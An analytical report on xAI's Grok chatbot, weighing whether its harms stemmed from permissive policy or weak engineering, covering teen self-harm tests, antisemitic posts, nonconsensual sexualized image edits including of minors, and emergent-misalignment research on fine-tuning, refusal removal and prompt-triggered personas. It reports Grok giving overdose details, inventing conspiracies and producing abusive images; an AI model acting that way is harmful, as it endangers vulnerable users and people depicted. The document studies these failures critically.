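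LatchBio found that nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model and not from filters, whereas the other models it tested relied mostly on outside controls. A narrow filter on an otherwise reckless model therefore can't explain Grok 4.6's success on disguised tasks. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse in LatchBio's tests, so a result for one version may not hold for another.

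### Self-harm and advice to teenagers

Grok did much worse in tests of its consumer products. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the Grok app, website and X account from November 2025 to January 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 and avoided sophisticated ways of bypassing Grok's limits. They rated the overall risk "Unacceptable".

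Grok responded properly only to the most explicit statements about self-harm. When testers joked about hurting themselves, it went along with the joke and did not suggest talking to an adult or contacting a crisis line. When one tester asked about self-harm, it gave dangerous information about overdoses. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok invented a government conspiracy to explain them. On X, it gave specific guidance on violence and illegal drugs to an account whose stated age was 14.

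xAI's figures look very different. It had listed self-harm among the subjects of its input filters since August 2025. In its 2026 tests, Grok 4.5 failed in 0.50 percent of conversations about self-harm or crisis and Grok 4.6 in 0.84 percent. The Grok 4.6 test was not trivial, because the model also failed if it missed an implied crisis or refused without directing the user to help. Common Sense Media had found exactly these faults.

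Both sets of results may be accurate. The teenagers' accounts used older models, and xAI could have improved Grok's responses by July. But when xAI published the cards for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, neither model was available in the Grok app, on the consumer website or on X. xAI sold them mainly through its developer interface, coding tools and add-ins for office software, and said the consumer products would follow. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as more a tool for coding and office work than a consumer chatbot. The good scores from 2026 therefore do not apply to the Grok that teenagers would have used at the time.

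A single refusal rate for Grok can be misleading, because a safe model doesn't guarantee that every product using it is safe. xAI says that Grok 4.6 has additional filters for self-harm, CSAM and weapons on "some deployment surfaces", which implies that others lack them. Common Sense Media found that Grok's X account was more permissive than the app with abuse, stereotypes and conspiracy theories.

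Common Sense Media did not publish failure rates or test rival chatbots alongside Grok, and it says other chatbots also miss warning signs of mental health problems. Its assessment is strong evidence that Grok was unsafe for teenagers, but weak evidence that Grok handled self-harm worse than its rivals.

### Antisemitic and extremist prompts

In January 2026, the Anti-Defamation League, which had condemned Grok's posts in July 2025, published a comparison of six AI models. People and AI systems assessed more than 25,000 chats with the models on 37 topics (ADL, 2026). According to Gizmodo, the chats included survey questions, open questions, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Tom's Guide reports that Grok scored lowest, with 21 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude scored highest, with 80.

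The index measures how well a chatbot detects and counters hateful material, which is different from refusing to help with a crime. A chatbot that summarized an extremist document accurately and without comment might lose points even if it endorsed none of it. Gizmodo also points out that antisemitism and anti-Zionism are different, and the index covers both, so part of each score depends on how the ADL judges political arguments about Israel. These choices affected all six models, though, and are unlikely to explain a 59-point gap.

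Grok's last place in the ADL's test and first place in LatchBio's biology test suggest that its limits depended heavily on the subject. That fits a developer that wants few restrictions on speech and strict ones on weapons. But the ADL published its results seven months before LatchBio, and xAI released several models in between, so some of the contrast may reflect improvement over time. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same version of Grok to separate the two explanations.

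In an earlier, broader comparison, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025) reports that the company's own tests found the model "less aligned" than others it offered directly through Azure, where it sells access to many companies' models. Microsoft warned customers of a higher risk of harmful content and said that Grok 4 scored lower on safety tests and on tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its limits. It also said that Grok 4 might be more likely than other models to produce explicit content.

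Microsoft published this warning within weeks of xAI reporting that Grok 4 answered almost no harmful requests. The companies may have tested different things, since xAI's requests concerned serious crimes and Microsoft's warning covers harmful content in general. Microsoft may also have tested Grok without the system prompt that xAI relied on. But Microsoft profits from selling Grok, so it had little reason to exaggerate the model's faults. Its finding makes xAI's near-zero scores less reassuring.

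### Permissive policy or too little investment

Even where Grok was clearly weaker than its rivals, the reason may have been limited resources rather than permissiveness. Reliable refusals are expensive because a developer has to write and translate thousands of examples, train filters, and pay people to attack the system before release. xAI was a young company, and its safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. A small team at a company with a very strict policy might also have forgotten to check the requests in other languages.

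The timing gives this explanation some support. After August 2025, xAI added new filters, more tests and outside evaluators, and reported better refusals of requests about biological and chemical weapons. It still disliked refusals, and its September 2026 biology post describes the danger of refusing legitimate research as "equally serious" as the danger of helping with misuse. xAI could evidently hold this view and still train a model to recognize a disguised threat.

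However, policy and investment are hard to separate fully, because a company that sees refusals mainly as an annoyance may be slow to fund good ones. xAI's internal budgets and the dates when it hired safety staff would help show whether it neglected this work because it was growing too fast or because its leaders did not value it.

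## Which harms came from permissiveness and which from weak engineering

xAI gave Grok looser limits than its rivals had, and it also ran Grok with thin safeguards, so critics can blame either for almost any of the scandals. Two questions help to tell these causes apart. Would the harm have occurred if xAI had kept its policy but had competent controls? And would it have occurred if xAI had adopted a stricter policy but kept the controls it had?

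Competent controls here would include a second person's approval of every prompt change, tests with ordinary and hostile messages before release, filters that enforce the company's written rules, and staff who can shut the system down quickly. They would enforce xAI's policy at the time without adding restrictions. A stricter policy would set limits typical of the largest AI companies, with a milder tone, more caution about politics, and no sexualized edits of real people's photographs.

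A harm came from weak engineering if better controls would have prevented it but a stricter policy would not, and from permissiveness if the reverse is true. If either change would have been enough, the harm needed both causes, and splitting the blame into percentages makes no sense. The answers below are judgments from public evidence, and the last column shows how well that evidence supports each one.

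| Incident | What the policy allowed | Instruction or feature | Missing control | Preventable by better controls / by a stricter policy? | Best-supported cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation answers that spared Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Criticism of public figures | Line telling Grok to ignore certain sources | Second person's approval | Yes / no | Steering and control failure | High |
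| "White genocide" replies, May 2025 | Discussion of contested political claims | Instruction to give a specific political response | Review that one person could not bypass; basic tests | Yes / no | Steering and control failure | High |
| Doubt about the number of Holocaust victims, May 2025 | Scepticism towards mainstream sources | Unauthorized edit, or the published "extremely skeptical" line | Tests on settled historical facts | Probably / unclear | Spillover, or a side effect of steering | Low |
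| Antisemitic posts and threats, July 2025 | Offensive and politically incorrect claims, but not hate speech | Retired lines about tone, offence and engagement | Tests before release; output filter | Yes / probably | Spillover and control failure | Medium |
| Searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Opinions on contested subjects | Search, with no instruction to consult Musk | Tests with opinion questions | Yes / probably | Control failure, made possible by permission to give opinions | Medium |
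| Topless video of Taylor Swift, August 2025 | Nudity, but not pornographic images of real people | Spicy mode | Block on real people's names | Yes / yes | Spillover and control failure | High |
| Bikini and underwear edits of adults, May 2025 and winter 2025–26 | Revealing edits, with no rule on consent | Photo editing in public replies | Consent check, which the policy did not require | No / mostly | Permissive policy | Medium |
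| Sexualized edits of children, winter 2025–26 | Revealing edits of adults only | Image editor on X | Age estimation | Mostly / mostly | Permissive policy and control failure | Medium |
| Undressing after the January 2026 ban | No revealing edits of real people | The remaining editing tools | Filters that withstand rewording | Yes / already stricter | Control failure | High |
| Dangerous answers to teenage test accounts, winter 2025–26 | Few limits for users treated as adults | Grok app, website and X account | Age checks; detection of crises | Probably / unclear | Control failure | Low |

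### Political instructions in February and May

The "white genocide" replies are the clearest case of harm from weak engineering. A stricter chatbot with the same controls on prompt edits could also have been steered into bringing up South Africa with people asking about baseball, though perhaps in more guarded words. A second approver or a few test questions would have stopped the edit that caused the replies.

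The February instruction about Musk and Trump supports this reading, because it made Grok leave out criticism, whereas the May instruction made Grok volunteer a political claim. One person's ability to change the prompt without anyone else's involvement can explain both instructions, but a preference for frank answers can't.

This conclusion would need revising if xAI's training had made Grok unusually easy to steer. Researchers could test this by giving several companies' models the same instruction and counting how often each mentions South Africa when asked about something else. If only Grok did so, its training would be partly to blame. But applying an instruction too widely is different from being permissive, and even the developer of a very strict chatbot wants it to follow instructions.

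### Whether testing could have caught the July posts

The July posts required both permissiveness and weak engineering. A more restrained company would probably never have told its chatbot that it was not afraid to offend people, so the accidental update would have restored some other outdated text. If that text had only made the chatbot too polite for 16 hours, nobody would have been harmed. xAI could also have prevented the posts while keeping its taste for offensive humour, by testing the update before releasing it.

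xAI's own investigation suggests that tests would have worked. To find out which lines were responsible, its engineers had to reproduce the bad replies, so the fault must have been regular enough to appear again in at least some threads.

The number of tests required depends on how often Grok failed. Suppose it produced an extremist reply in one out of every 100 hostile threads. The chance that 300 such test threads would all pass is:

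0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Testers would therefore have had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If Grok failed in only one thread out of 1,000, they would have needed about 3,000 threads for the same chance. Both rates are invented, but xAI used several thousand requests in the safety tests it published that August, so it could have tested even the larger number of threads.

The calculation assumes that testers would have included threads in which neo-Nazis goaded the chatbot. That was reasonable to expect after Microsoft's experience with Tay, and xAI said it tested for the range of people found on X.

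In the same month, Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called xAI's failure to publish a safety report for Grok 4 "reckless". He wondered which tests the company had run and "whether they were done properly", according to Fortune (2025). Marks was writing about the new model, not the posts, but his questions also apply to the 7 July update, because xAI has never said whether it tested that either.

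Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026), on behalf of Devin Kim, an engineer whom xAI fired in September 2025, argues that the July posts resulted from "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" meant to overcome a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. It adds that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he perceived as "woke". If these claims are right, the posts resulted partly from xAI's attempt to change Grok's opinions, not only to permit more of them.

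Kim was studying Grok's political bias when the posts appeared, so he may well know more than outsiders. But his lawyers don't quote the instructions or explain how he knows their purpose. They also connect the episode with Grok 4, which xAI launched the day after the posts. Wanting less "woke" answers could explain some of the political changes the New York Times measured that month, but not why Grok helped plan a break-in at Will Stancil's home. A general instruction to match the thread and engage the user explains both kinds of reply, so spillover remains the better-supported explanation.

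### Bikini edits and the missing consent rule

xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses did not cover ordinary bikini pictures, so better enforcement would have done little to protect most of the adults whom users digitally undressed that winter.

The limit on nudity shows that xAI could restrict these edits when it wanted to. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, citing The Washington Post, reports that Grok typically refused to create nudes but agreed to put people in revealing clothes. This limit held mainly on X, where Grok's refusals often roughly matched xAI's policy.

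No published document shows that anyone at xAI formally decided to allow bikini edits without consent. But during 2025 it became hard to believe that the company had overlooked the problem, an explanation that would make the gap in its rules look more like poor engineering. The Washington Post reports that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In June, a post on X about the undressing requests got more than 27 million views. One person who worked with Grok's image generator often saw such requests from the spring onwards, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

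The 90 percent figure is one former worker's impression, and it may not describe the whole year because xAI blocked some requests in May. But by December, xAI had seven months of evidence about how people would use a photo editor on X. It then launched a more convenient one for every user without a rule on undressing people, and leaving the rules unchanged after that many warnings was a policy decision.

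Several critics blame Grok's design. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told The Washington Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other AI service for altering images. He said that merging the editing tools into X had let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale. In January, a group of state attorneys general wrote that xAI had marketed its permissiveness and that the ability to make nonconsensual intimate images "appears to be a feature, not a bug", according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Demands Action from xAI*.

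The attorneys general have good support for their claim about the marketing. But xAI advertised permissive content in general, so the attorneys general would need evidence of intent to show that it also wanted images of people who had not consented. The case against the design doesn't depend on intent, because a company can choose a feature for its popularity and accept a harm it would rather have avoided.

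### What happened when the policy became stricter

The ban of 14 January 2026 was a rough test of a stricter policy with weak controls. The Washington Post found that Americans could still create revealing images of real people in the Grok app after the announcement. In April, X's safety team said it prohibited people from "using our tools to undress real people". But in June reporters found sexualized deepfakes on Grok's website, and the companies removed them only after being asked about them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Virginia's investigators were still getting such images in November.

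A stricter rule would therefore not have protected everyone. The test also makes xAI's earlier controls look better than they were, because the company had improved its filters and advertised new safety jobs by then. Yet Grok's older limit on nudes shows that a simple rule could prevent a lot of abuse on X despite weak controls. A rule against undressing people would probably have had a similar effect, so the table lists these edits as mostly preventable by policy. Counting public edits before and after 14 January with the same method would give a better answer.

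xAI blames the remaining problem on "bad actors" who misuse the tool, according to HeadTopics' *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. But when it first sued a user, in July 2026, it was also facing lawsuits that held xAI itself responsible, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

Users' malice cannot be used to determine which of xAI's decisions mattered, because xAI would have had the same users with a stricter policy or better filters. Malice is therefore constant in both of the test's questions.

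### Children and the problem of age

xAI never permitted sexualized pictures of children, so these pictures look at first like a pure control failure. X did have a control for such material, but it was the wrong kind. According to The Washington Post, X typically found CSAM by comparing images with a database of known illegal ones. That can catch an old photograph that someone uploads again. It doesn't catch a picture that Grok made a few seconds earlier, because no such picture is in the database yet.

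In a CNN report carried by KEYT, an unnamed source with knowledge of xAI also doubted whether the company was still using outside screening tools such as Thorn and Hive. One person's doubt doesn't establish that xAI had dropped them.

Allowing revealing edits of adults made the missing control much more dangerous, because Grok then had to judge from a photograph whether a stranger was an adult. If xAI had refused revealing edits of every real person, Grok would not have needed to make that judgment. The stricter rule would have protected many children even if xAI's software for estimating age had been poor or nonexistent.

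xAI was also slow to use the simplest control it had. In July 2025 it removed a line from Grok's published prompt on the day of the antisemitic posts. When the sexualized images were spreading, its published safety guidelines had not changed for two months, according to *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. xAI updated its public collection by hand, so the guidelines in use may have been different. If they were the same, xAI left a questionable instruction in place that it could have edited within minutes.

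Age also matters for text. Common Sense Media's testers posed as teenagers and found poor age verification and dangerous answers. Better age checks would have kept some adult answers away from children without changing what adults could ask for. But they wouldn't have helped an adult in a crisis whose warning signs Grok missed. Nobody has published enough about Grok's rules for such conversations to establish whether its policy contributed, so this row has low confidence.

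### What former staff say about safety at xAI

The Washington Post has published the most substantial account of xAI's safety work. Its reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared retribution, and neither company responded to detailed questions.

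Two people told the newspaper that xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Its small size helps explain why xAI's early safety tests were thin, but is weaker evidence about who was supposed to check edited photographs.

X's own safety staff had found the problem with photographs but struggled to work out which team at xAI to tell. This was a failure of organization, and it could have happened at a company with much stricter rules. xAI and X had been one company since March 2025, so management could have fixed it.

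Three senior safety staff then announced in early December that they were leaving, a few weeks before xAI launched the image editor. KEYT identifies them as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led a team on the safety of the models' training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. Around that time, Musk held the meeting at which he complained about limits on Grok Imagine. The timing suggests a connection, but no published account shows that the meeting caused them to leave.

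Kim, speaking under his own name, describes a longer dispute. His lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight claim that he complained about a lack of safety resources in December 2024, after xAI released its image model, and about Grok giving help with bombs and biological weapons the following month. They say that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, told him and others that "AI safety is useless" and resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. In July, Kim proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Ba fired him on 15 September, the week Kim planned to present his work to the company's leaders.

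The dates and named witnesses make these claims easier to check than an anonymous quotation. One witness is Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, who objected to the dismissal during the meeting, according to the lawyers. But Kim wants damages, including for shares he lost when xAI fired him, and a complaint gives only the plaintiff's side. xAI and SpaceX had not commented when Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reported on the lawsuit. xAI published test results and filters for biological weapons in August, soon after Kim says he asked for better safeguards, so somebody at the company evidently supported at least part of this work.

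Two unnamed former employees gave The Verge a still harsher description. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration*. Taken literally, this is false, because xAI had published tests and filters by then. The former employee may have meant that safety staff had no influence over product decisions, which would fit the other accounts better.

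The accounts disagree about Musk's attitude to safety. Kim's lawyers say he expected proper safety testing and had to step in when Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required in the EU. The Verge's source says Musk saw safety measures as censorship and deliberately pushed for a less restricted model. Ashley St. Clair, who is in a custody dispute with Musk, told The Washington Post that he had shown her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'".

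These accounts may describe different things. Kim was working on political and racial bias as well as weapons, and Musk had his own reasons to want better measurements of political bias. He could have supported such tests, and wanted the company to obey the law, while resenting limits on jokes and nudity. If so, the reports are stronger evidence that Musk disliked content restrictions than that he opposed all controls.

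Departures in general are weaker evidence. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026. Musk said some departures were part of a restructuring to improve speed. A month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026), he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. This sounds like an admission of weak engineering, but he did not say he meant xAI's safeguards.

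### Whether one cause produced the other

The staffing reports support a serious objection to the two-way test. A company that sees restraint as censorship will probably also hire fewer people to enforce it. If so, a company with the same policy and competent controls would be unlikely to exist, and asking what it would have done tells us little about xAI.

Weak controls may also have helped to produce the permissive policy. In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, The Verge's report on the departures, a former employee says that Grok turned towards sexual content partly because xAI had let its safety team go, leaving little or no safety review. On this account, staff who might have argued against Spicy mode or the image editor were no longer there. However, the former employee did not say when the team left, and xAI had introduced Ani and Spicy mode months before the three safety leaders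 announced that they were leaving.

The Washington Post reports that xAI originally told several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's training data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 this had changed, and one person was told that it was fine to label AI-generated nude images of people. A model that has seen little sexual material will be bad at producing such images even if a filter fails. Training it on this material removes that protection, so the filters have to work much better. xAI's permissive policy therefore increased the engineering it needed.

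xAI's hurry to attract users could have produced both the permissive policies and the weak engineering, even if the company was not hostile to safety. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app store, and Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds", which tracked how long people spent talking to it. Sexual content might keep users talking longer, while extra tests would delay releases. Grok's daily downloads were 72 percent higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same days of December. David Evan Harris of the University of California at Berkeley, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told The Washington Post that AI companies in general were loosening their limits on images of real people to show that they were growing.

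Permissiveness and weak engineering may share a cause, but their effects can still be assessed separately. Musk's dislike of limits could explain both the "maximally based" prompt and the missing test, and the test would still have caught the July posts.

xAI's record was also too uneven for one attitude to explain all of it. In February 2025, Grok told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI's engineering chief called this a "really terrible and bad failure" and said the company had patched it, according to Fortune (2025). Blocking one answer is far easier than checking consent in millions of photographs, but the episode shows that xAI would restrict Grok when an answer alarmed it enough. By 2026 it had also trained a model that got the best combined score in LatchBio's biology test.

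The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers on safety, concluded in its summer 2025 index that all the major companies still lacked robust safety strategies, according to Fortune's report on Grok 4. Because less permissive companies shared this weakness, it is harder to attribute xAI's failures to its permissive attitude, although xAI could still have been worse than the others.

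The objection does hold for anyone trying to predict how a company will behave. A customer who knows only that a developer boasts about having few limits might reasonably worry about its testing too. Researchers would need staffing and incident records from many developers, not just one, to find out how often permissive policies and weak testing occur together.

### Sexual content without real people

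Supporters of a permissive policy can reply that a developer could allow sexual content about invented adults and apply strict checks to real people. Musk described a similar policy in January 2026, saying that with adult settings switched on, Grok in the United States would allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", comparable to an R-rated film. As stated, the rule protects real people and avoids over-refusal. Grok's failures since then show that xAI did not enforce the protection for real people, but they are weak evidence that enforcing it is impossible.

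Civitai, a website where people share image-generating models and the pictures they make with them, allows sexual images of invented adults but not of real people. It used to host models that imitated particular real people, and some users made sexual images with them despite the rule. In May 2025, Civitai banned all content depicting real people.

The new rule is easier to enforce because Civitai can remove a model that imitates an actress without checking what each user does with it. The equivalent for Grok would be to refuse every sexual edit of a photograph of a person. But people can still share the banned models elsewhere, and 404 Media later found thousands of them on Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. The ban also did not satisfy Civitai's card-payment provider, which objected to explicit AI-generated content whether or not it showed real people, and stopped serving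 the site in the month of the ban.

Civitai's experience only partly supports the reply. It shows that a service can keep allowing adult content while adopting a much stricter rule about real people. But it is hard to say how well the rule works without an independent count of the images that still get through. The problem would also be harder for Grok, because its users can upload a photograph of anyone they know, and a list of famous names would not protect a classmate or a neighbour.

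## What the Grok case shows for slippery-slope arguments

Someone who makes a slippery-slope argument may not object to the first step. Volokh's law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Frederick Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which Volokh draws on, calls the first step the "instant case" and the feared one the "danger case".

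On either definition, the argument is a prediction, and it fails if B could follow but probably won't. The Incidental Economist explains Schauer's point with taxes. A government that can tax incomes could in theory take all of them and wreck the economy, but it has no incentive to, so the power to tax does not create a slippery slope. Schauer thought that many slope claims were exaggerated and deserved scepticism.

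In Grok's case, a slippery slope could occur in three places. After granting one permission, xAI's managers might grant the next more easily. A model made more permissive on one subject might refuse less on others. And users might respond to a vague limit by testing how much it allows. Each slope needs separate evidence, since a company can become steadily more lenient while its model still refuses to help with weapons.

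### How one permission can lead a company to the next

Volokh wrote about legislators, voters and judges. His main example is whether gun registration makes later confiscation by the government more likely. Registration might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege. It might discourage some people from buying guns, leaving fewer voters who would oppose confiscation. Or it might make confiscation cheaper, because the police would know which houses to search. Volokh found the last of these fairly plausible for guns and the other two less so.

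The easiest slippery-slope mechanism to find at xAI is also the one in which each step reduces the work needed for the next. Once the company had a model that could take a photograph as input, letting users edit photographs took little extra work, and letting them do it in public replies took little more. This explains why xAI could take these steps, but its reasons for wanting to take them need a separate explanation.

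The Grok case also has a possible parallel to shrinking opposition. Three senior safety staff announced in December 2025 that they were leaving, a few weeks before X launched its image editor. If earlier permissions drove them out, the company lost some of the people most likely to object to the next one. Nobody has shown that this is why they left, and the comparison with a legislature is limited because Musk, as the dominant owner, could have overruled them if they had stayed.

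Volokh also says that people tolerate small changes because they have limited time for policy questions, and that those who fight every change look petty or extreme. Journalists lose interest too, and he doubts that many would cover the sixth or seventh step in a sequence. An engineer at a company that mocks caution might well hesitate to object to one more editing button. However, Spicy mode dropped the limit on nudity outright, which was not a small change, and the press covered it heavily.

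Judges are supposed to follow precedent, whereas xAI could reverse its earlier decisions whenever it liked. But a company still has to justify its decisions to staff and customers, and a justification for one decision can also support others. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats slippery slopes in law and ethics mainly as one argument leading to another. For example, xAI's instruction to assume good intent was a sensible reason to write erotica about invented characters, but it equally supported editing a stranger's photograph to put them in a bikini.

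A middle position can also collapse because it is hard to administer. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, part of the same article republished on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, gives the example of American obscenity law. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the First Amendment exception for obscenity, partly because the test for it seemed difficult to apply. "Sexual images, but only of people who consent" is also a hard middle position to administer, since software can't determine from a photograph whether the person consented. Civitai, the model-sharing site, dealt with a similar difficulty by banning all content that depicted real people. Administrative difficulty can therefore push a company towards either a looser rule or a stricter one.

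xAI's image launches are compatible with several of these mechanisms. They are equally compatible with separate decisions by an owner who had wanted fewer limits all along. Volokh left case studies out of his main argument for this reason, writing that it is generally very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another.

### What training on one subject does to the rest

A slippery slope inside the model would not require anyone at xAI to change their mind. The best-known evidence for one is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes and extends. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer whose code contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The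 team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

Some of the replies were malicious, including praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports such replies in roughly 20 percent of responses from GPT-4o and about 50 percent from the newer GPT-4.1. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training on bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven across test questions.

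Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity before and after training and found a pattern they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Plausibly, the model learns from the bad examples what sort of character it is playing, and then plays it everywhere.

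This result doesn't readily apply to Grok, which xAI gave a rebellious character and which later praised Hitler, because the training examples in these experiments were harmful answers, not rude or permissive ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had never trained to refuse. It scored 7 percent on their measure of misalignment because of failures in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but its answers were not generally malicious. Such a model would presumably still help with many dangerous requests, but it doesn't suggest crimes like bank robbery to users who only say they need money.

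Another of their results is less reassuring. When they used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for wrong answers, helpful-only versions became substantially more misaligned than versions with safety training. With ordinary fine-tuning, safety training made no meaningful difference. A model without refusals may therefore be harmless in ordinary conversation but easier to make misaligned through further training.

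A closer test of a permissive policy would remove some refusals without teaching the model anything harmful. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, did this with two small open models, Mistral and Qwen. They collected the requests that each model refused on one subject, and trained it to make those refusals less likely. They did not show it any harmful answers. Then they measured how often it refused requests on other subjects, and how often it deflected harmless prompts. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

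| Model | Safety requests refused | Cybersecurity | Bias | Toxicity | Harmless prompts deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 94 | 67 | 96.5 | 100 | 42 |
| Mistral, cybersecurity refusals removed | 64 | 6 | 94.5 | 99 | 44.5 |
| Mistral, safety refusals removed | 37 | 10 | 39.5 | 96.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen, original | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 51.5 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity refusals removed | 91 | 10 | 94.5 | 100 | 47 |
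| Qwen, safety refusals removed | 18 | 13 | 62 | 71 | 10.5 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had little effect on bias and toxicity, although Mistral also became noticeably laxer on safety. Removing the broader safety refusals had much larger effects, and both models then refused very few cybersecurity requests, even though nobody had trained them to accept any. Mushtaq and colleagues link this difference to how Mistral represents these subjects internally. Its representation of safety overlaps with those of every other subject they tested, while its representation of cybersecurity overlaps mainly with that of safety.

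Including examples of proper refusals in the training partly undid the damage. Mistral's cybersecurity score was then 69.5, slightly above the original, but its bias score reached only 56.5.

The experiment is good evidence that loosening one limit can loosen others, at least in small models, and that how far the loosening spreads depends on the subject. It did not loosen limits on humour, politics or erotica, so it can't show where xAI's permissions would have led. Grok's own record is mixed. xAI admitted in 2025 that earlier versions had been willing to help with serious crime, but by 2026 Grok combined loose limits on speech with the best overall result in LatchBio's biology test.

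### From training to instructions

xAI says that old lines in the system prompt caused Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 and that the model itself had not changed. None of these experiments reproduces that situation, so their results about fine-tuning apply to the posts only by analogy.

Research on personas is closer to the Grok case, because a line such as "maximally based" gives a model a character to play. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) altered the internal activity of two small open models, rather than their prompts, and found that the persona affects whether the model expresses a refusal. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that three commercial models refused requests for hateful text less often when the prompt gave them a persona, but the size of the drop varied greatly between models.

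*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that giving four models personas shifted their toxicity in a fairly consistent direction, but their refusals rose in some cases and fell in others. If the same is true of Grok, a chatbot that insults people more does not necessarily refuse less, and a developer has to test for both. The differences between models also suggest that a model's training helps determine how much a persona can change its behavior. This gives some support to Ian Bicking's objection that a small change to the prompt should not have been enough to produce Nazi posts.

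Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. In ordinary tests, the resulting models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers added a system prompt instructing the models to format their answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25 percent for the 90 percent mixture and 22 percent for one with only 20 percent insecure code. A developer could therefore see almost nothing wrong in ordinary tests and later trigger the bad behaviour with a harmless-looking edit to the prompt.

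The same researchers fine-tuned models on a Hitler persona, using training prompts that presented the behaviour as acceptable. The models then behaved well in ordinary tests, but the training prompt could still bring out misaligned answers, and so could harmless system prompts of a similar form. The persona closely resembles "MechaHitler", but these models had learned it from examples chosen to teach it, and there is no evidence that xAI did anything similar. The result shows that a harmless instruction can bring out bad behaviour that a model learned in training but does not usually show. If Grok had learned an extremist character in this way, xAI's explanation of the July posts would be incomplete, because the prompt would have triggered a problem already in the model.

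Grok's training data included posts from X, which are a plausible source of a hateful character. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. A large number of hateful posts may therefore change a chatbot's behavior less than a much smaller set of examples in which an assistant gives hateful answers.

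### Users at a vague line

A vague limit can also slip because of the people who test it. Volokh imagines a law against "racial, sexual, and religious epithets". The law would clearly cover some words and not others, but a judge could decide either way on "Bible-thumper". Each ruling on an unclear word gives the next judge a new example to compare with, so the limit can move a long way without anyone deciding to move it.

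xAI's ban on pornographic pictures of real people had an uncertain zone too, which included bikinis, underwear and transparent clothes. At least one user probed it in May 2025, asking Grok to go further after it had put a woman in her underwear. Grok's earlier replies in a thread could also serve as precedents of a kind, both for other users and for Grok itself.

Most of the requests that winter don't look like probing, though. People asked for a bikini picture, Grok complied at once, and millions of similar pictures followed after Musk shared one of himself. Users were copying a request that already worked. To find a slippery slope among them, researchers would have to follow individual users over time and check whether those who got a mild picture went on to ask for a more explicit one. The published counts come from samples of images, so they can't show this.

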